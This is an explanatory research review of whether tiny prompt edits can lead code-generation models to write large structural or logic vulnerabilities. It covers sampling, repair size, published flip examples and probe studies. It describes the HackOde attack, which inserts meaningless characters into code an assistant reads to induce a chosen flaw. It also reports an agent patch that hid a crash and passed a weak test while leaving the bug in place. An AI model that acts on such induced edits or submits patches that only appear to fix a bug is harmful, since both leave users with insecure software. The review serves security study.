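# Whether small prompt edits can trigger large or semantic vulnerabilities in AI-generated code

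## The question and why it is open

Code generation models are language models that write code from a prompt, on their own or inside a coding assistant. The security of that code can depend on very small details of the prompt. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) asked one such model for a function that unpacks an archive, and the model included a check that keeps every file inside the destination folder. When a stray letter replaced the comma after "otherwise" in the specification, the model omitted the check, so a malicious archive could write files elsewhere on the machine.

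It is an open question whether an edit that small can do much more damage, such as leading a model to build a web application that does not consistently enforce who may see whose records. Below, an input edit is any change to what the model reads: the request, the surrounding code, the comments, or the system prompt (standing instructions that a vendor places ahead of the user's request). A flip is a change from secure to vulnerable output, or the reverse, after such an edit.

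### How a model turns a prompt into code

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token is roughly 3.5 English characters for the company's Claude models. Other models split text differently, so the short Python tasks that Sternfeld and colleagues used average 100 tokens for Qwen3-Coder and 117 for CodeLlama, both openly available models. Common words tend to stay whole while unfamiliar strings break into smaller pieces, so a single wrong character can replace one token with several.

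The model computes a score for every token that might come next, based on the tokens of the prompt. Noble explains in *What is LLM temperature?* that a function called softmax converts those scores into probabilities. The model picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text until the program is complete. Every token of code therefore becomes part of the input for all the code after it. Many current models also write reasoning before the code, using the same procedure.

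How the model picks depends on a setting called temperature. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature stretches the gaps between the scores and a high one squeezes them. The database company Neo4j gives worked figures for three candidate words (their scores, to judge by the percentages, lie one point apart):

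| Temperature | "spaceman" | "toy" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2.0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Temperature affects the probabilities of the candidate tokens but not their ranking. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the top-ranked token approaches 1. Always choosing the most probable next token is greedy decoding, often called "temperature 0".

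Experimenters like greedy decoding because it removes random sampling. If the same prompt always yields the same code, one run before an edit and one run after it are enough to show that the edit made the difference. Greedy decoding comes close to this in practice, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0. A careful experiment therefore includes a null edit, in which the experimenter runs the unchanged prompt again and counts how often the security verdict changes.

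Several of the models that developers now use do not offer greedy decoding. Pozo Ramos's *temperature*, a reference entry for Python programmers, notes that Anthropic rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) include a similar warning for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove the temperature setting unless they switch reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow. On models like these, any prompt, edited or not, has some chance of yielding vulnerable code. An edit can shift that chance, but detecting the shift takes many runs of both prompts. A single before-and-after pair would be decent evidence under greedy decoding, but it is very weak evidence for these models.

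### What a vulnerability is

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its owner didn't mean to allow, such as handing over another customer's file. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the standard catalogue of the types of mistake that cause such flaws, with a number for each type.

*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) compares how different models answer the same prompts. One prompt asks for a Python function that takes a name from a web address and opens the image file with that name. Google's Gemini pasted the name straight into the file path, so a visitor who sends a name containing "../" can get out of the image folder and read other files. This weakness is called path traversal (CWE-22). IBM's watsonx answered the same prompt with code that the analysis did not flag for CWE-22. Another prompt targeted CWE-306, missing authentication for a critical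 function. Perplexity's answer to it used plain-text passwords, which is a different weakness (CWE-522, insufficiently protected credentials). The researchers caught this because they checked every program for all 12 weaknesses in the study, not just the one its prompt targeted.

A CWE number identifies the kind of mistake but not its extent. Missing authentication can mean one absent line above one function, or an application with no real login system. Some CWE entries also cover flaws that are hard to detect from the code without knowing what the application is for. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) describes one such flaw in Graylog, a log-management program with many users, where the software failed to keep one account's authority separate from another's (CWE-285, improper authorization). A legitimate operation breaks a Graylog-specific rule about who may perform it on whose behalf,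 without any crash or malformed input.

### What experiments have and have not settled

Vulnerable code is common even when nobody has tampered with the prompt. Pearce and colleagues (2021, cited by Sternfeld and colleagues) found vulnerabilities in roughly 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions in security-sensitive scenarios. An insecure program written after a prompt edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit caused the vulnerability, unless the model wrote a secure program without the edit.

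It is reasonably well established that, under that condition, small edits can change whether a short function is secure. Sternfeld and colleagues found such changes after random edits, in several programming languages. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues examined three methods designed to make generated code safer and found that all three degraded severely under minor changes to the input. Researchers are also studying which features of a prompt matter. *The Language of Security* (2026), for example, examines how a prompt's syntax affects code from open models.

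Nobody can yet say the same about two more serious kinds of flaw, structural flaws and logic flaws. Repairing a structural flaw requires new or reorganised code, often in several places. A reviewer can recognise a logic flaw only by knowing what the application is meant to allow, as in the Graylog case. Typical test tasks leave little room for either kind. For example, a function that unpacks an archive doesn't handle users, roles or sessions.

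Complete applications can contain large or semantic vulnerabilities, but experiments on them have tended to change a large part of the prompt. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to build each application from two prompts, which were byte-for-byte identical except for a section of security requirements added to the end of one. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) made a similar comparison across 400 web applications, again adding a whole block of security instructions. These designs can show the effect of asking for secure code, but not the effect of a small edit such as a typo.

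Part of this gap exists because the experiments require so much computation. To find the few edits that matter, an experimenter has to generate and score thousands of programs per model. Sternfeld and colleagues say they left out the leading closed models for this reason and because their method needs access to a model's internal states. Testing applications that an agent takes many steps to build, instead of short functions, would require even more computation. Scoring would also be harder. A test for path traversal can try to read a forbidden file and be reused on many programs, but a test for broken authorization has to encode who should be able to do what in that particular application.

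The gap also matters more now than it did when assistants mostly completed single lines. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* points out that agents now build entire web applications and decide how to handle login, sessions and input checks, often without a human reading the relevant code.

### Existence, control and frequency

"Can a small edit cause a large vulnerability?" is really three questions.

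- Existence: does any small edit do this to any task?
- Control: can someone choose a large flaw in advance and then find a small edit that produces it?
- Frequency: how often do ordinary edits do it?

If an attacker can use small prompt edits to cause vulnerabilities deliberately, or if ordinary edits cause them with any frequency above zero, then the effect exists. But its existence alone wouldn't show that attackers can control it or how often it occurs. Control and frequency are also independent. An attacker might rely on a string of characters that no one would type by accident, while ordinary typos might occasionally break an application in ways that no one could control.

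A single case would be enough to show that a small prompt edit can trigger a large or semantic vulnerability. The model would have to write a sound application from the original prompt and one with a structural or logic flaw from the edited prompt, and repeated runs of both would have to rule out chance. The edit must also leave the requirements unchanged. If someone deletes "not" from "guests must not delete records", a model that lets guests delete records has followed a different request. The experimenter may search for such a case as selectively as she likes, starting with the most fragile task she can find.

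A failed search proves much less than a successful one because there are so many possible edits. A prompt of 600 characters allows more than 30,000 substitutions of a single letter, and more than 460 million combinations of two. Vendors of coding assistants would benefit most directly from knowing whether any small edit can trigger a large or semantic vulnerability. One confirmed case disproves an assurance that typos are harmless and gives the vendor a concrete test for its next model.

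Control is a stronger claim than existence, because the searcher must choose the target flaw before the search begins. Severe flaws found by chance would show only that such flaws exist. Control should be measured by the share of these pre-chosen targets that the searcher hits. Published attacks fix their targets beforehand, but the targets can be very small. In HackOde, an attack presented in *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* (Zeng, Go and colleagues, 2025), the attacker picks a flawed program nearly identical to the correct one. Success there does not establish whether the same method could remove an authorization scheme.

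People who assess attacks most need to know whether an attacker can control which flaw an edit produces, because an attacker who has chosen the flaw already knows where to look for it in the victim's software. They also need to know how reliably an edit works when the rest of the input changes, because an attacker can usually alter only one part of the input, such as a web page the assistant reads, and cannot see how the user will phrase the question.

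For frequency, a striking example is of almost no use, and what counts is the sample. The edits have to resemble what people really do to prompts, and the tasks have to resemble what people really ask for. The quantity of interest is a difference between two rates:

$$\Delta = P(\text{flip to a large flaw after an ordinary edit}) - P(\text{the same flip after a null edit})$$

The second term keeps the model's own randomness from being counted as an effect of the edit. Real prompts vary enough to make the question worth asking. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, starts from the observation that users differ widely in how precisely, emotionally and noisily they describe coding tasks. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025), generated code became less secure as prompts became less well formed, and the pattern held when the researchers changed the wording but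 kept the meaning. However, this trend across levels of prompt quality does not isolate the effect of one small edit, let alone one that leads to a structural flaw.

Developers need to know how often small prompt edits cause large flaws so they can decide whether to recheck a hastily typed request and how much to review the resulting code. Even if an experimenter tries 3,000 independent edits and sees no large flaw, the true rate could still be as high as about one in a thousand, at 95% confidence. A developer who sends a few dozen prompts a week might accept that rate. For a vendor that handles a million prompts a day, even a rate of one in 100,000 would mean ten such flaws every day, if each prompt contained one ordinary edit.

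## What counts as a large vulnerability and a small edit

A vulnerability can be large in at least three senses. The secure and vulnerable programs can differ in many tokens. The vulnerable program can need a lot of new code to become secure. Or the program can break one of the application's own rules, so that a reviewer who doesn't know who is supposed to do what would see nothing wrong.

A program can be large in one of these senses and small in the others, so evidence about one sense may be useless for judging another. The senses are easy to confuse because they often occur together.

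### Output difference, repair size and intended rules

The difference between two outputs is the easiest to measure, by counting the tokens to delete or insert to turn one program into the other. But style heavily affects this count. A model that answers the same prompt twice can choose different variable names and a different kind of loop, and the two programs may then differ in half their tokens while being equally secure.

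Repair size ignores style. It is the smallest change that would make a given vulnerable program secure while keeping its function. Write $d(p, q)$ for the number of tokens to delete or insert between programs $p$ and $q$, and $S$ for the set of all programs that do the job and are secure. The repair size of a vulnerable program $v$ is then

$$r(v) = \min_{p \in S} d(v, p)$$

The secure program $s$ that the model wrote from the original prompt belongs to $S$ too. Pasting it back in is therefore one possible repair, and

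$$r(v) \le d(v, s)$$

Repair size can't exceed the output difference, but code with a large output difference can still need only a small repair. This limits what some attack studies can show. If an attacker picks a target program two tokens away from the correct one, the repair size is at most two, however well the attack works.

In practice, nobody can list every program in $S$, so a repair that someone writes gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest repair. Anyone who claims that a flaw needs a large repair has to argue that every short repair would fail.

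Code is conveniently measured in lexical tokens, the units that a programming language's parser reads. Each name, number, string, operator and bracket counts as one. A count in model tokens would vary from model to model. A flaw is local if editing a few tokens in one place would repair it, and ten is a reasonable upper limit. Some flaws fall between local and structural, and for those the token count is more informative than a label.

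The third meaning of "large" concerns knowledge. *Discovery or Memorization?* sorts vulnerabilities by the kind of rule they break. Some break rules of the language runtime, such as those for memory and threads. Others break rules that hold for any program that uses a database, a file system or a shell. The rest are logic flaws, which break rules specific to one application's users, resources and workflows.

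A logic flaw can be very short. Suppose an invoicing application looks up an invoice by its number:

```python
# any customer can open any invoice
db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", (invoice_id,))

# customers can open only their own
db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ? AND owner_id = ?",
           (invoice_id, user.id))
```

The repair adds seven tokens if the words inside the SQL text count separately. The faulty line doesn't look wrong by itself, and the same query would be fine on a public shop's product table.

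The flaw in Graylog, the log-management program, is about as small. Its code for creating access tokens (credentials that let a program act for a user) looked up the account that would own the new token but checked the permissions of the person requesting it. An ordinary user could therefore create a token with an administrator's authority. Checking the right account fixes the flaw.

A vulnerability can also require a large repair without being semantic. If several threads of a program change the same data without locking, an experienced reviewer can see the problem without knowing what the application is for, but the repair may have to touch every place where the threads use that data.

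### Three published pairs

Zeng and colleagues printed the smallest of the three pairs. A Windows program asks DirectX, Microsoft's graphics library, for a histogram of an image. It sets aside a buffer with room for `histogramBinCount` numbers, then passes the library the buffer and its size in bytes:

```cpp
(histogramBinCount) * sizeof(float)        // correct
(histogramBinCount + 1) * sizeof(float)    // vulnerable
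```

The vulnerable version overstates the buffer's size in one number, so the library can write past the buffer's end. The output difference and the repair size are both two tokens. Zeng and colleagues kept the difference small because a model is more likely to produce a flawed program that closely resembles the correct one. Repair size doesn't determine how much harm a flaw allows, and the harm here can be severe. They note that an attacker could use this mistake to control the user's device remotely.

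The archive function that lost its path check is more instructive. In the secure output that Sternfeld and colleagues printed, the model defined a helper, `is_within`, that tests whether a path lies inside the destination folder. A loop applied this test to every file in the archive and raised an exception at the first failure. The function called `tar.extractall(dest_path)` to unpack the archive only after the loop finished.

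The helper and the loop total 80 tokens, all of which are missing from the output after the edit. That output also has 26 new tokens, which check that the archive and the destination exist, and one return statement has moved. The two outputs therefore differ by about 110 tokens, more than the 61 tokens in the entire vulnerable function.

The repair can nevertheless be tiny:

```python
tar.extractall(dest_path, filter='data')
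```

This adds four tokens. According to the Python documentation's *tarfile* page, the "data" filter refuses files whose paths lead outside the destination. A refusal raises an exception, and the function already returns `False` on exceptions, as its specification requires. Bandit, a security scanner for Python, began accepting this call with the GitHub change *filter data is safe for tarfile extractall*.

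The filter has been the default since Python 3.14. On that version, the vulnerable function blocks the malicious archive without any change, so its repair size for this attack is zero. On a Python release without the filter argument, a programmer would have to write a check by hand, and the repair would grow to dozens of tokens. Because the repair size of the same code depends on the platform, an experimenter has to choose the versions before measuring anything.

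The security test matters too. The 80-token guard compares paths with `commonprefix`, a function that works character by character. If the destination is `/tmp/out`, the guard also lets through a file headed for `/tmp/outside`. Sternfeld and colleagues' benchmark counted this program as secure, but a stricter test might not. (The filter is no complete protection either. Python's documentation still tells programmers never to extract untrusted archives without inspecting them.)

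Sternfeld and colleagues' other full example is a C++ function that lists the contents of a directory. The secure version starts a new process and hands the directory to the `ls` program as a separate argument. After an edit that turned "path" into "LotY", the model wrote a version that pastes the directory into a command line for the shell:

```cpp
// secure: no shell reads the directory name
execlp("ls", "ls", "-l", dir_path.c_str(), (char*)NULL);

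// vulnerable: the shell interprets whatever the name contains
popen(("ls -l " + dir_path).c_str(), "r")
```

If a user supplies `tmp && echo hacked!` as the directory, the shell also runs `echo hacked!`. The two function bodies have almost nothing in common. The vulnerable version replaces about 70 tokens of the printed secure version (the listing omits the code that reads the result) with 74 others.

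Restoring the original design would mean rewriting the function. A shorter repair keeps the shell but moves the directory name out of the command text:

```cpp
setenv("D", dir_path.c_str(), 1);
popen("ls -l \"$D\"", "r")
```

The shell now treats the name as a single argument, whatever characters it contains. This repair inserts 14 tokens and deletes nine, 23 in total. If a local flaw is one that can be repaired by changing at most ten tokens, this repair is too long for the flaw to count as local. But the changes cover two neighbouring lines, so the flaw is hardly structural. A shorter repair may exist.

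| Vulnerable program | Output difference | Smallest repair found | Requires knowing the application's rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer size with "+ 1" | 2 tokens | 2 tokens | No |
| Archive without path check | about 110 tokens | 4 tokens (none on Python 3.14) | No |
| Directory listing through a shell | about 140 tokens | 23 tokens | No |
| Invoice query without owner condition | 7 tokens | 7 tokens | Yes |

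Sternfeld and colleagues use "structural" more loosely, for flaws usually fixed by adding a guard or a processing step, as in the archive function. They contrast these with flaws fixed by changing one setting, such as a weak algorithm. Both kinds occur within one short function, so "structural" in their paper does not mean that the repair is large or spread across a program.

### An application without sessions

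None of the published pairs contains a structural flaw in the stricter sense, but a hypothetical version of the earlier invoicing application can illustrate one. It has eleven pages: a login page, a page for creating invoices, and nine pages that read or change them. The login page checks the password and sends the visitor on, but the server keeps no session, or record that the browser has logged in. Anyone who knows the address of another page can open it. The invoice table has no column for the owner.

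In Flask, a small Python framework for web applications, a fairly economical repair would look like this (leaving out import lines):

| Change | Places | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Set a signing key and store the user in a session at login | 2 | 19 |
| Turn away visitors who have no session | 1 | 26 |
| Add an owner column to the invoice table | 1 | 5 |
| Save the owner when a customer creates an invoice | 1 | 8 |
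| Add an owner condition to nine queries | 9 | 72 |
| Total | 14 | 130 |

Even a skilled programmer could not fully repair this program in ten tokens. A complete repair has to identify the visitor, save the owner of each invoice and compare the two, and these steps belong to different parts of the program. Blocking visitors who are not logged in takes only 26 tokens, because Flask can run one check before every page. With that check alone, one logged-in customer could still open another's invoices, because the program does not store who owns them. A very short patch could take the whole site offline, but then the program would no longer do its job.

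A high total can also come from repetition. If forty queries paste a visitor's text straight into SQL, a programmer has to change all forty, but each change fixes its own query regardless of the others, so it makes more sense to call these forty local flaws than one large vulnerability. In the invoicing application, by contrast, the owner conditions are useless until the login page creates sessions and the table stores owners.

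### How large real repairs are

Security patches give a rough idea of how common large repairs are in ordinary software. *Investigating Vulnerability-Fixing Commits* (Almeida and Andrade, 2025) reports that such patches typically don't affect many files or lines. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) covers 6,464 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. The commits (recorded sets of changes) that introduced them were typically broader and more complex than the commits that fixed them. However, the kernel's maintainers apply the label "vulnerability" to almost any fix for a weakness or an unexpected result, so some of these fixes repair bugs that other projects wouldn't count.

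Programmers often make simple changes in these patches. *Not Just Any Example* (2026) lists the nine most frequent actions in a sample of C and C++ security patches. Roughly two thirds of the actions on that list add, remove or change a precondition, which is a test that must pass before the program continues. The archive guard is a check of this kind.

But short repairs can be spread across several places in the code. In *Fixseeker*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 11,900 vulnerability-fixing commits in six programming languages and found that over 70% changed more than one separate block of lines. The average commit changed about 12 blocks, with averages of about 7 for C and C++ and 19 for PHP, a language used mainly for websites. The higher PHP average could mean that flaws in web applications need wider repairs, but it could also reflect a few enormous commits or looser habits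 about what goes into a commit.

In most of the multi-block fixes that Cheng and colleagues examined by hand, the blocks depended on one another or repeated the same pattern. In their example, a function in a Linux driver for wireless cards used a station number without checking that it was in range. The developers added the check, made the function return an error code, and changed the calling code to pass the error on. The fix comes to about 32 lexical tokens in three places.

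An eight-token check that returns early from the function would also have stopped the out-of-range access, but the calling code would still have reported success. Whether that check counts as a repair depends on how strictly one reads "keeping its function". Developers write patches they want to maintain, and these may not be the shortest possible.

In Cheng and colleagues' data, severe flaws needed somewhat wider repairs on average. Of the fixes with several blocks, 68.5% addressed flaws rated high or critical, but so did 57.3% of the fixes with a single block.

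*Beyond a Single Commit* (2026) found 3,269 vulnerability patches in open-source projects, of which 756 (23%) consisted of more than one commit. Most of these had two to four commits, and the longest had 19. Many came from large projects that maintain several versions at once, which spreads a fix over more commits without making the flaw larger. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) examined why some vulnerabilities receive several patches, prompted by the many entries in the National Vulnerability Database that list more than one security patch for the same vulnerability.

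Raw patch size can overstate or understate the change needed to fix a vulnerability. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) checked developers' patches by hand and found that many included changes unrelated to the vulnerability, which they removed. A patch can also be too small to fix the underlying mistake. In their example from mruby, a compact version of the Ruby language, the compiler sometimes failed to pack a function's arguments in the form that another component required, and the program crashed later in that component. The developers corrected one condition in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash, which stopped the reported crash but left the compiler's mistake in place.

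That agent's patch would have passed a test that only replayed the original crash. The three best agents in PatchBench each passed such a test on more than 97% of tasks, but solved fewer than 60% when Shen and colleagues tried more attacks and checked that the program still behaved correctly. An experimenter who uses a weak test to measure repair size will therefore misclassify some structural flaws as local.

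None of these datasets gives repair sizes for model-written code, but they suggest that a random sample of vulnerabilities would include many with short repairs, whatever their cause. If a study of such a sample found only local flaws after small edits, one reason could be that it had few chances to find anything else. Researchers who want larger flaws may have to build tasks for them, as *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did by placing vulnerabilities across interacting parts of a code repository.

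### Measuring the edit

"Small" is also ambiguous for edits. The simplest measure is the number of characters changed. Changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" replaces one character, and changing "path" to "LotY" replaces three. This measure suits typing errors better than synonyms, since replacing "folder" with "directory" changes most of the letters but hardly any of the meaning.

Counting tokens measures an edit in units closer to what the model receives. Sternfeld and colleagues included edits that replace one token with another that the model represents similarly. Each of these counts as a single-token edit, no matter how many letters change. The drawback, again, is that the count depends on the model.

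A third way to measure an edit's size is by the share of the input it changes. In Sternfeld and colleagues' study, where prompts average 100 to 146 tokens, one token is about 0.7% to 1% of the input. Shares are misleading when inputs differ in length. For a coding agent that has read 50,000 tokens of files and instructions, 1% is 500 tokens, enough to add a full page of security requirements, which is too much to count as a small edit. A study should therefore report the absolute size of an edit and give the share only as extra information.

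None of these measures how much an edit changes the prompt's meaning. If the invoicing prompt includes "show the invoices of the user", a typo that turns "user" into "users" changes one character and probably one token, but the instruction then seems to cover everybody's invoices. A developer could also reword the whole prompt and still ask for exactly the same application.

### What the edit does to the request

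Whatever its size, an edit either leaves the request as it was, removes a security cue from it, or turns it into a request for insecure code. A security cue is a word or phrase that hints at danger without changing what the program should do, such as "user-provided" in "user-provided directory".

Judging both the secure and the vulnerable program against the edited prompt separates edits that ask for insecure code from the rest. An edit is relevant to the question if the secure program is still a correct answer and the vulnerable one is still a bad answer. Typos normally pass this test. Deleting "user-provided" also passes, as long as strangers will in fact be able to choose the directory. Adding "skip the login for now" fails because the developer has then asked for a program without a login. Mistyping "user" as "users" fails for the same reason, even though it changes only one character.

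Some published examples are hard to classify. Sternfeld and colleagues attribute the directory-listing flip to the loss of the word "path", which they say had hinted to the model that the directory was untrusted. But the edited sentence still contains "user-provided directory", and a later line of the prompt still describes the parameter as "The user-provided directory path", so the hint remained in two places. It seems safer to treat this edit as an ordinary typo that left the request intact, and the explanation as a guess.

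Another of their prompts describes a function that builds a web address from a domain and a subdomain, with worked examples such as the input "subdomain" and the address that should result. The researchers found that edits to these examples often made the model omit validation of the subdomain. But if a random letter changes in the input and not in the expected address, the prompt contradicts itself, and even the secure program no longer reproduces the example. Such edits change the request without making it a request for insecure code, so an experimenter would do best to report them separately.

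Attack strings are easier to classify. In HackOde, the attacker adds meaningless characters to correct code that the assistant reads. The request is unchanged because the user's question stays the same and the code still shows the right solution.

The removal of cues is much harder to judge for logic flaws. If an edit deletes the sentence "customers may see only their own invoices" from a prompt, it removes the rule itself as well as a hint, and a reviewer who reads only the edited prompt could not say that the resulting application breaks that rule. To test cue removal on logic flaws, an experimenter therefore has to state the rule a second time, in a part of the input that the edit does not touch. The edit can then delete a reminder, for instance in the description of a single page, while the application's rules remain the same.

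## How a small edit could change much of the code

Repairing the invoicing application that lacks sessions takes 130 tokens, but a single choice near the start may be enough to produce the flaw, because the later code depends on that choice. How easily a model writes such a flaw therefore depends more on the number of separate decisions behind it than on the length of the flawed code.

### One early choice can redirect the rest

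A model's probability of writing a particular program is a product with one factor per token, which He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, write as

$$P(\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{t=1}^{|\mathbf{x}|} P(x_t \mid \mathbf{h}_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\mathbf{h}_{<t}$ denotes the hidden states, the numbers the model computes from all the text before that position, including the prompt. A different token early in the program changes the hidden states after it, which changes every later factor.

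Suppose a model starts the invoicing application by importing what it needs from Flask. If the import line includes `session`, the login page will probably store the user in a session, and the other pages can look the user up there. If the line lacks `session`, the model is more likely to write a login page that only checks the password, and then to repeat that pattern on later pages. A difference of one name in the import line thus grows to more than a hundred tokens by the end of the program.

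In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for such turning points in ordinary text. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answer a question with greedy decoding. Then, at each token of the answer, they swapped in every alternative with a probability of at least 5% and let the model finish the answer 30 times from each one. From these completions, they estimated which final answer the model was likely to reach at each point.

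For one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until token 34. There the model wrote "Mia" where it might have written "Robin", and the continuations converged on the wrong actress, Mia Sara. Some turning points were much less obvious, as in a maths problem where the likely result depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by".

Bigelow and colleagues tested 30 questions or story openings for each of seven tasks, none of which involved code. Using a statistical model, they found at least one abrupt change, or turning point, in 63% of answers on a letter puzzle, 27% to 43% on the maths and general-knowledge tasks, 7% of short stories, and none of the answers about coin flips. A follow-up, *Forking Fast* (2026), warns that sampling noise can look like a turning point, and it models the likely outcome as flat or slowly drifting between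 real turning points. If code behaves similarly, most tokens in a program are not turning points, and most changes of wording will have no effect on security.

These experiments forced changes in the output, whereas a prompt edit acts before the model reaches a turning point, by shifting the probabilities there.

### How far an edit has to push

Suppose a model gives probability 0.52 to an opening that leads to a secure application and 0.48 to one that leads to an insecure application. It is convenient to measure an edit's push in log-odds, the logarithm of one probability divided by the other. The log-odds of the insecure opening are

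$$\ln\frac{0.48}{0.52} \approx -0.08$$

If an edit adds 0.1, they become 0.02, and the probability of the insecure opening rises to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.02}} \approx 0.505$$

With greedy decoding, this edit switches the model from always writing the secure application to always writing the insecure one. With sampling at temperature 1, the share of insecure applications rises from 48% to about 50.5%. An experimenter would need about 6,300 runs of each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the 5% significance level.

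The change looks much larger under greedy decoding, but the same small shift in the model's probabilities produces both results. Sampling from the original prompt already had a 48% chance of producing the insecure design, so the edit did not introduce a design the model would otherwise have avoided.

| Probability of secure opening | Push that reverses the greedy choice | Insecure share before the edit | Insecure share after a push of 0.1 |
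|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.08 | 48% | 50.5% |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 40% | 42.4% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1% | 1.1% |

These figures do not depend on the size of the program. A push of 0.1 reverses a nearly balanced choice whether three tokens or three thousand depend on it, but hardly affects a choice where the model strongly favours one option. A small edit is therefore most likely to cause a large flaw on tasks where the model is already about equally likely to choose a sound design or an unsound one.

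### Five omissions with one cause or with five

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a single choice determines whether the application is secure. A sceptic can reply that a broken authorization scheme usually lacks several protections, and that the model makes a separate choice about each.

Take five protections, each of which the model omits in 10% of its outputs. If the omissions are independent, all five occur together with probability

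$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

or once in 100,000 outputs. If one early plan governs all five, they occur together in 10% of outputs, which is 10,000 times as often.

The two cases also differ in how much an edit has to change the model's decisions. For all five independent omissions to occur together in half of the outputs, an edit would have to raise the rate of each from 10% to 87%, an increase of 4.1 in log-odds on five separate decisions. If a single plan leads to all five omissions, an increase of 2.2 on that one decision is enough.

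Real programs probably lie somewhere between these extremes, and even a weak correlation between omissions makes it much more likely that all five protections are missing together. Suppose the model treats 10% of requests as quick demonstrations, and in a demonstration it omits each protection half the time, independently of the others. In its other outputs, it omits each one 5.6% of the time, which keeps the overall rate at 10%. All five protections are then missing in about 0.3% of outputs, roughly 300 times as often as under full independence. If the model instead omits each protection in 90% of demonstrations, the figure rises to 5.9%.

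One missing protection can cause others to be missing because parts of the code depend on each other. If the login page creates no session, none of the invoicing application's nine queries can check who owns the records, so all nine will be wrong even if the model has no general tendency to omit protections. Other protections are largely unrelated in the code. Hashing passwords doesn't make it easier or harder to check the names of uploaded files, so only some general tendency in the model would cause it to omit both.

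An early mistake makes later ones more likely but not inevitable. The prompt remains part of the input throughout, so a rule such as "customers may see only their own invoices" affects the probabilities each time the model writes a query. A model that left sessions out of the login page might add them when it writes the first page that needs them.

So it is more plausible that a small edit could cause large flaws if many of a model's security decisions share a cause. Some research on the inner workings of models bears on whether they do.

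### Looking for the decision before the code

If a model determines a program's security early, its hidden states might show signs of this before it writes any code. Sternfeld and colleagues looked for such signs with probes, small classifiers that predict something about the output from a hidden state. They used the randomly edited prompts from their main experiment. For each combination of model, programming language and task, they trained a probe on the hidden state at the prompt's last token to predict whether the resulting program would be both functional and secure. They included only combinations where at least 10% of the edits changed that outcome, and they tested each probe on a held-out fifth of the data.

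They scored the probes by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. The AUC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random prompt that led to a good program than to a random prompt that led to a bad one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1.

The average AUC was about 0.70 for each of the three models. Across flaws, it ranged from 0.857 for resource exhaustion to 0.584 for a weak setting of the signature algorithm DSA. Sternfeld and colleagues sorted 18 kinds of flaw into two groups of nine. In input-handling flaws, the program passes outside input to something sensitive, such as a database query, without checking or cleaning it. These had a mean AUC of 0.753. Insecure defaults, such as a weak algorithm or an unsafe file permission, had a mean of 0.674.

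Of the 81 possible pairs of an input-handling flaw and an insecure default, the input-handling flaw has the higher AUC in 68. If the two groups were alike, the probability of a difference at least this large would be 0.009.

Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the model makes structural choices before it starts writing. Repairing an input-handling flaw usually changes the shape of the function, while choosing a stronger algorithm changes only one word, so the model can make that choice when it reaches the word. If so, larger security decisions tend to come earlier, which would support the idea that one edit can affect many lines.

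The evidence for this reading is rather thin. Much depends on how the researchers sorted the flaws, which they did by hand and acknowledge nobody has verified independently. They may have drawn the line after seeing the results, since their account begins with where the highest and lowest scores cluster. They also explain away two exceptions. They say a flaw in the use of AES encryption scores high for an insecure default because its repair takes several statements, while XPath injection (letting a visitor's text alter a search of an XML document) scores low for an input-handling flaw because its repair is local. Moving each flaw to the other group, as these explanations suggest, increases the gap between the means from 0.079 to 0.106 and the count from 68 pairs to 79. The result therefore depends considerably on how two of the 18 flaws are sorted.

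Part of what the probes detected may also be whether the model can handle the edited prompt at all, rather than whether its code is secure. The probes were trained to predict code that is both functional and secure, so a program that didn't work counted as bad. When Sternfeld and colleagues trained probes to predict functionality alone, the same gap appeared, with means of 0.731 and 0.675 (p = 0.031).

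It is also hard to infer when the model decides. Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the whole program, including any choice of a weak algorithm, apart from small numerical variations in the hardware. An AUC measures how easily a simple classifier can read the result from one layer of the network. A low AUC might mean that the model decides later, or that the information is already there in a form the probe can't use. Sternfeld and colleagues propose a good check, which is to probe hidden states while the model is writing. These probes should predict insecure defaults much better than before, and input-handling flaws about as well.

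*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) reports a stronger signal before generation. Di Cicco predicted whether a small Qwen model would solve programming tasks on its first attempt, with an AUC of 0.881 on 444 tasks, or 0.842 after removing the linear effect of prompt length. But a probe that compares different tasks can score well by detecting which tasks are hard. Sternfeld and colleagues' probes couldn't do this because each compared edited versions of a single prompt.

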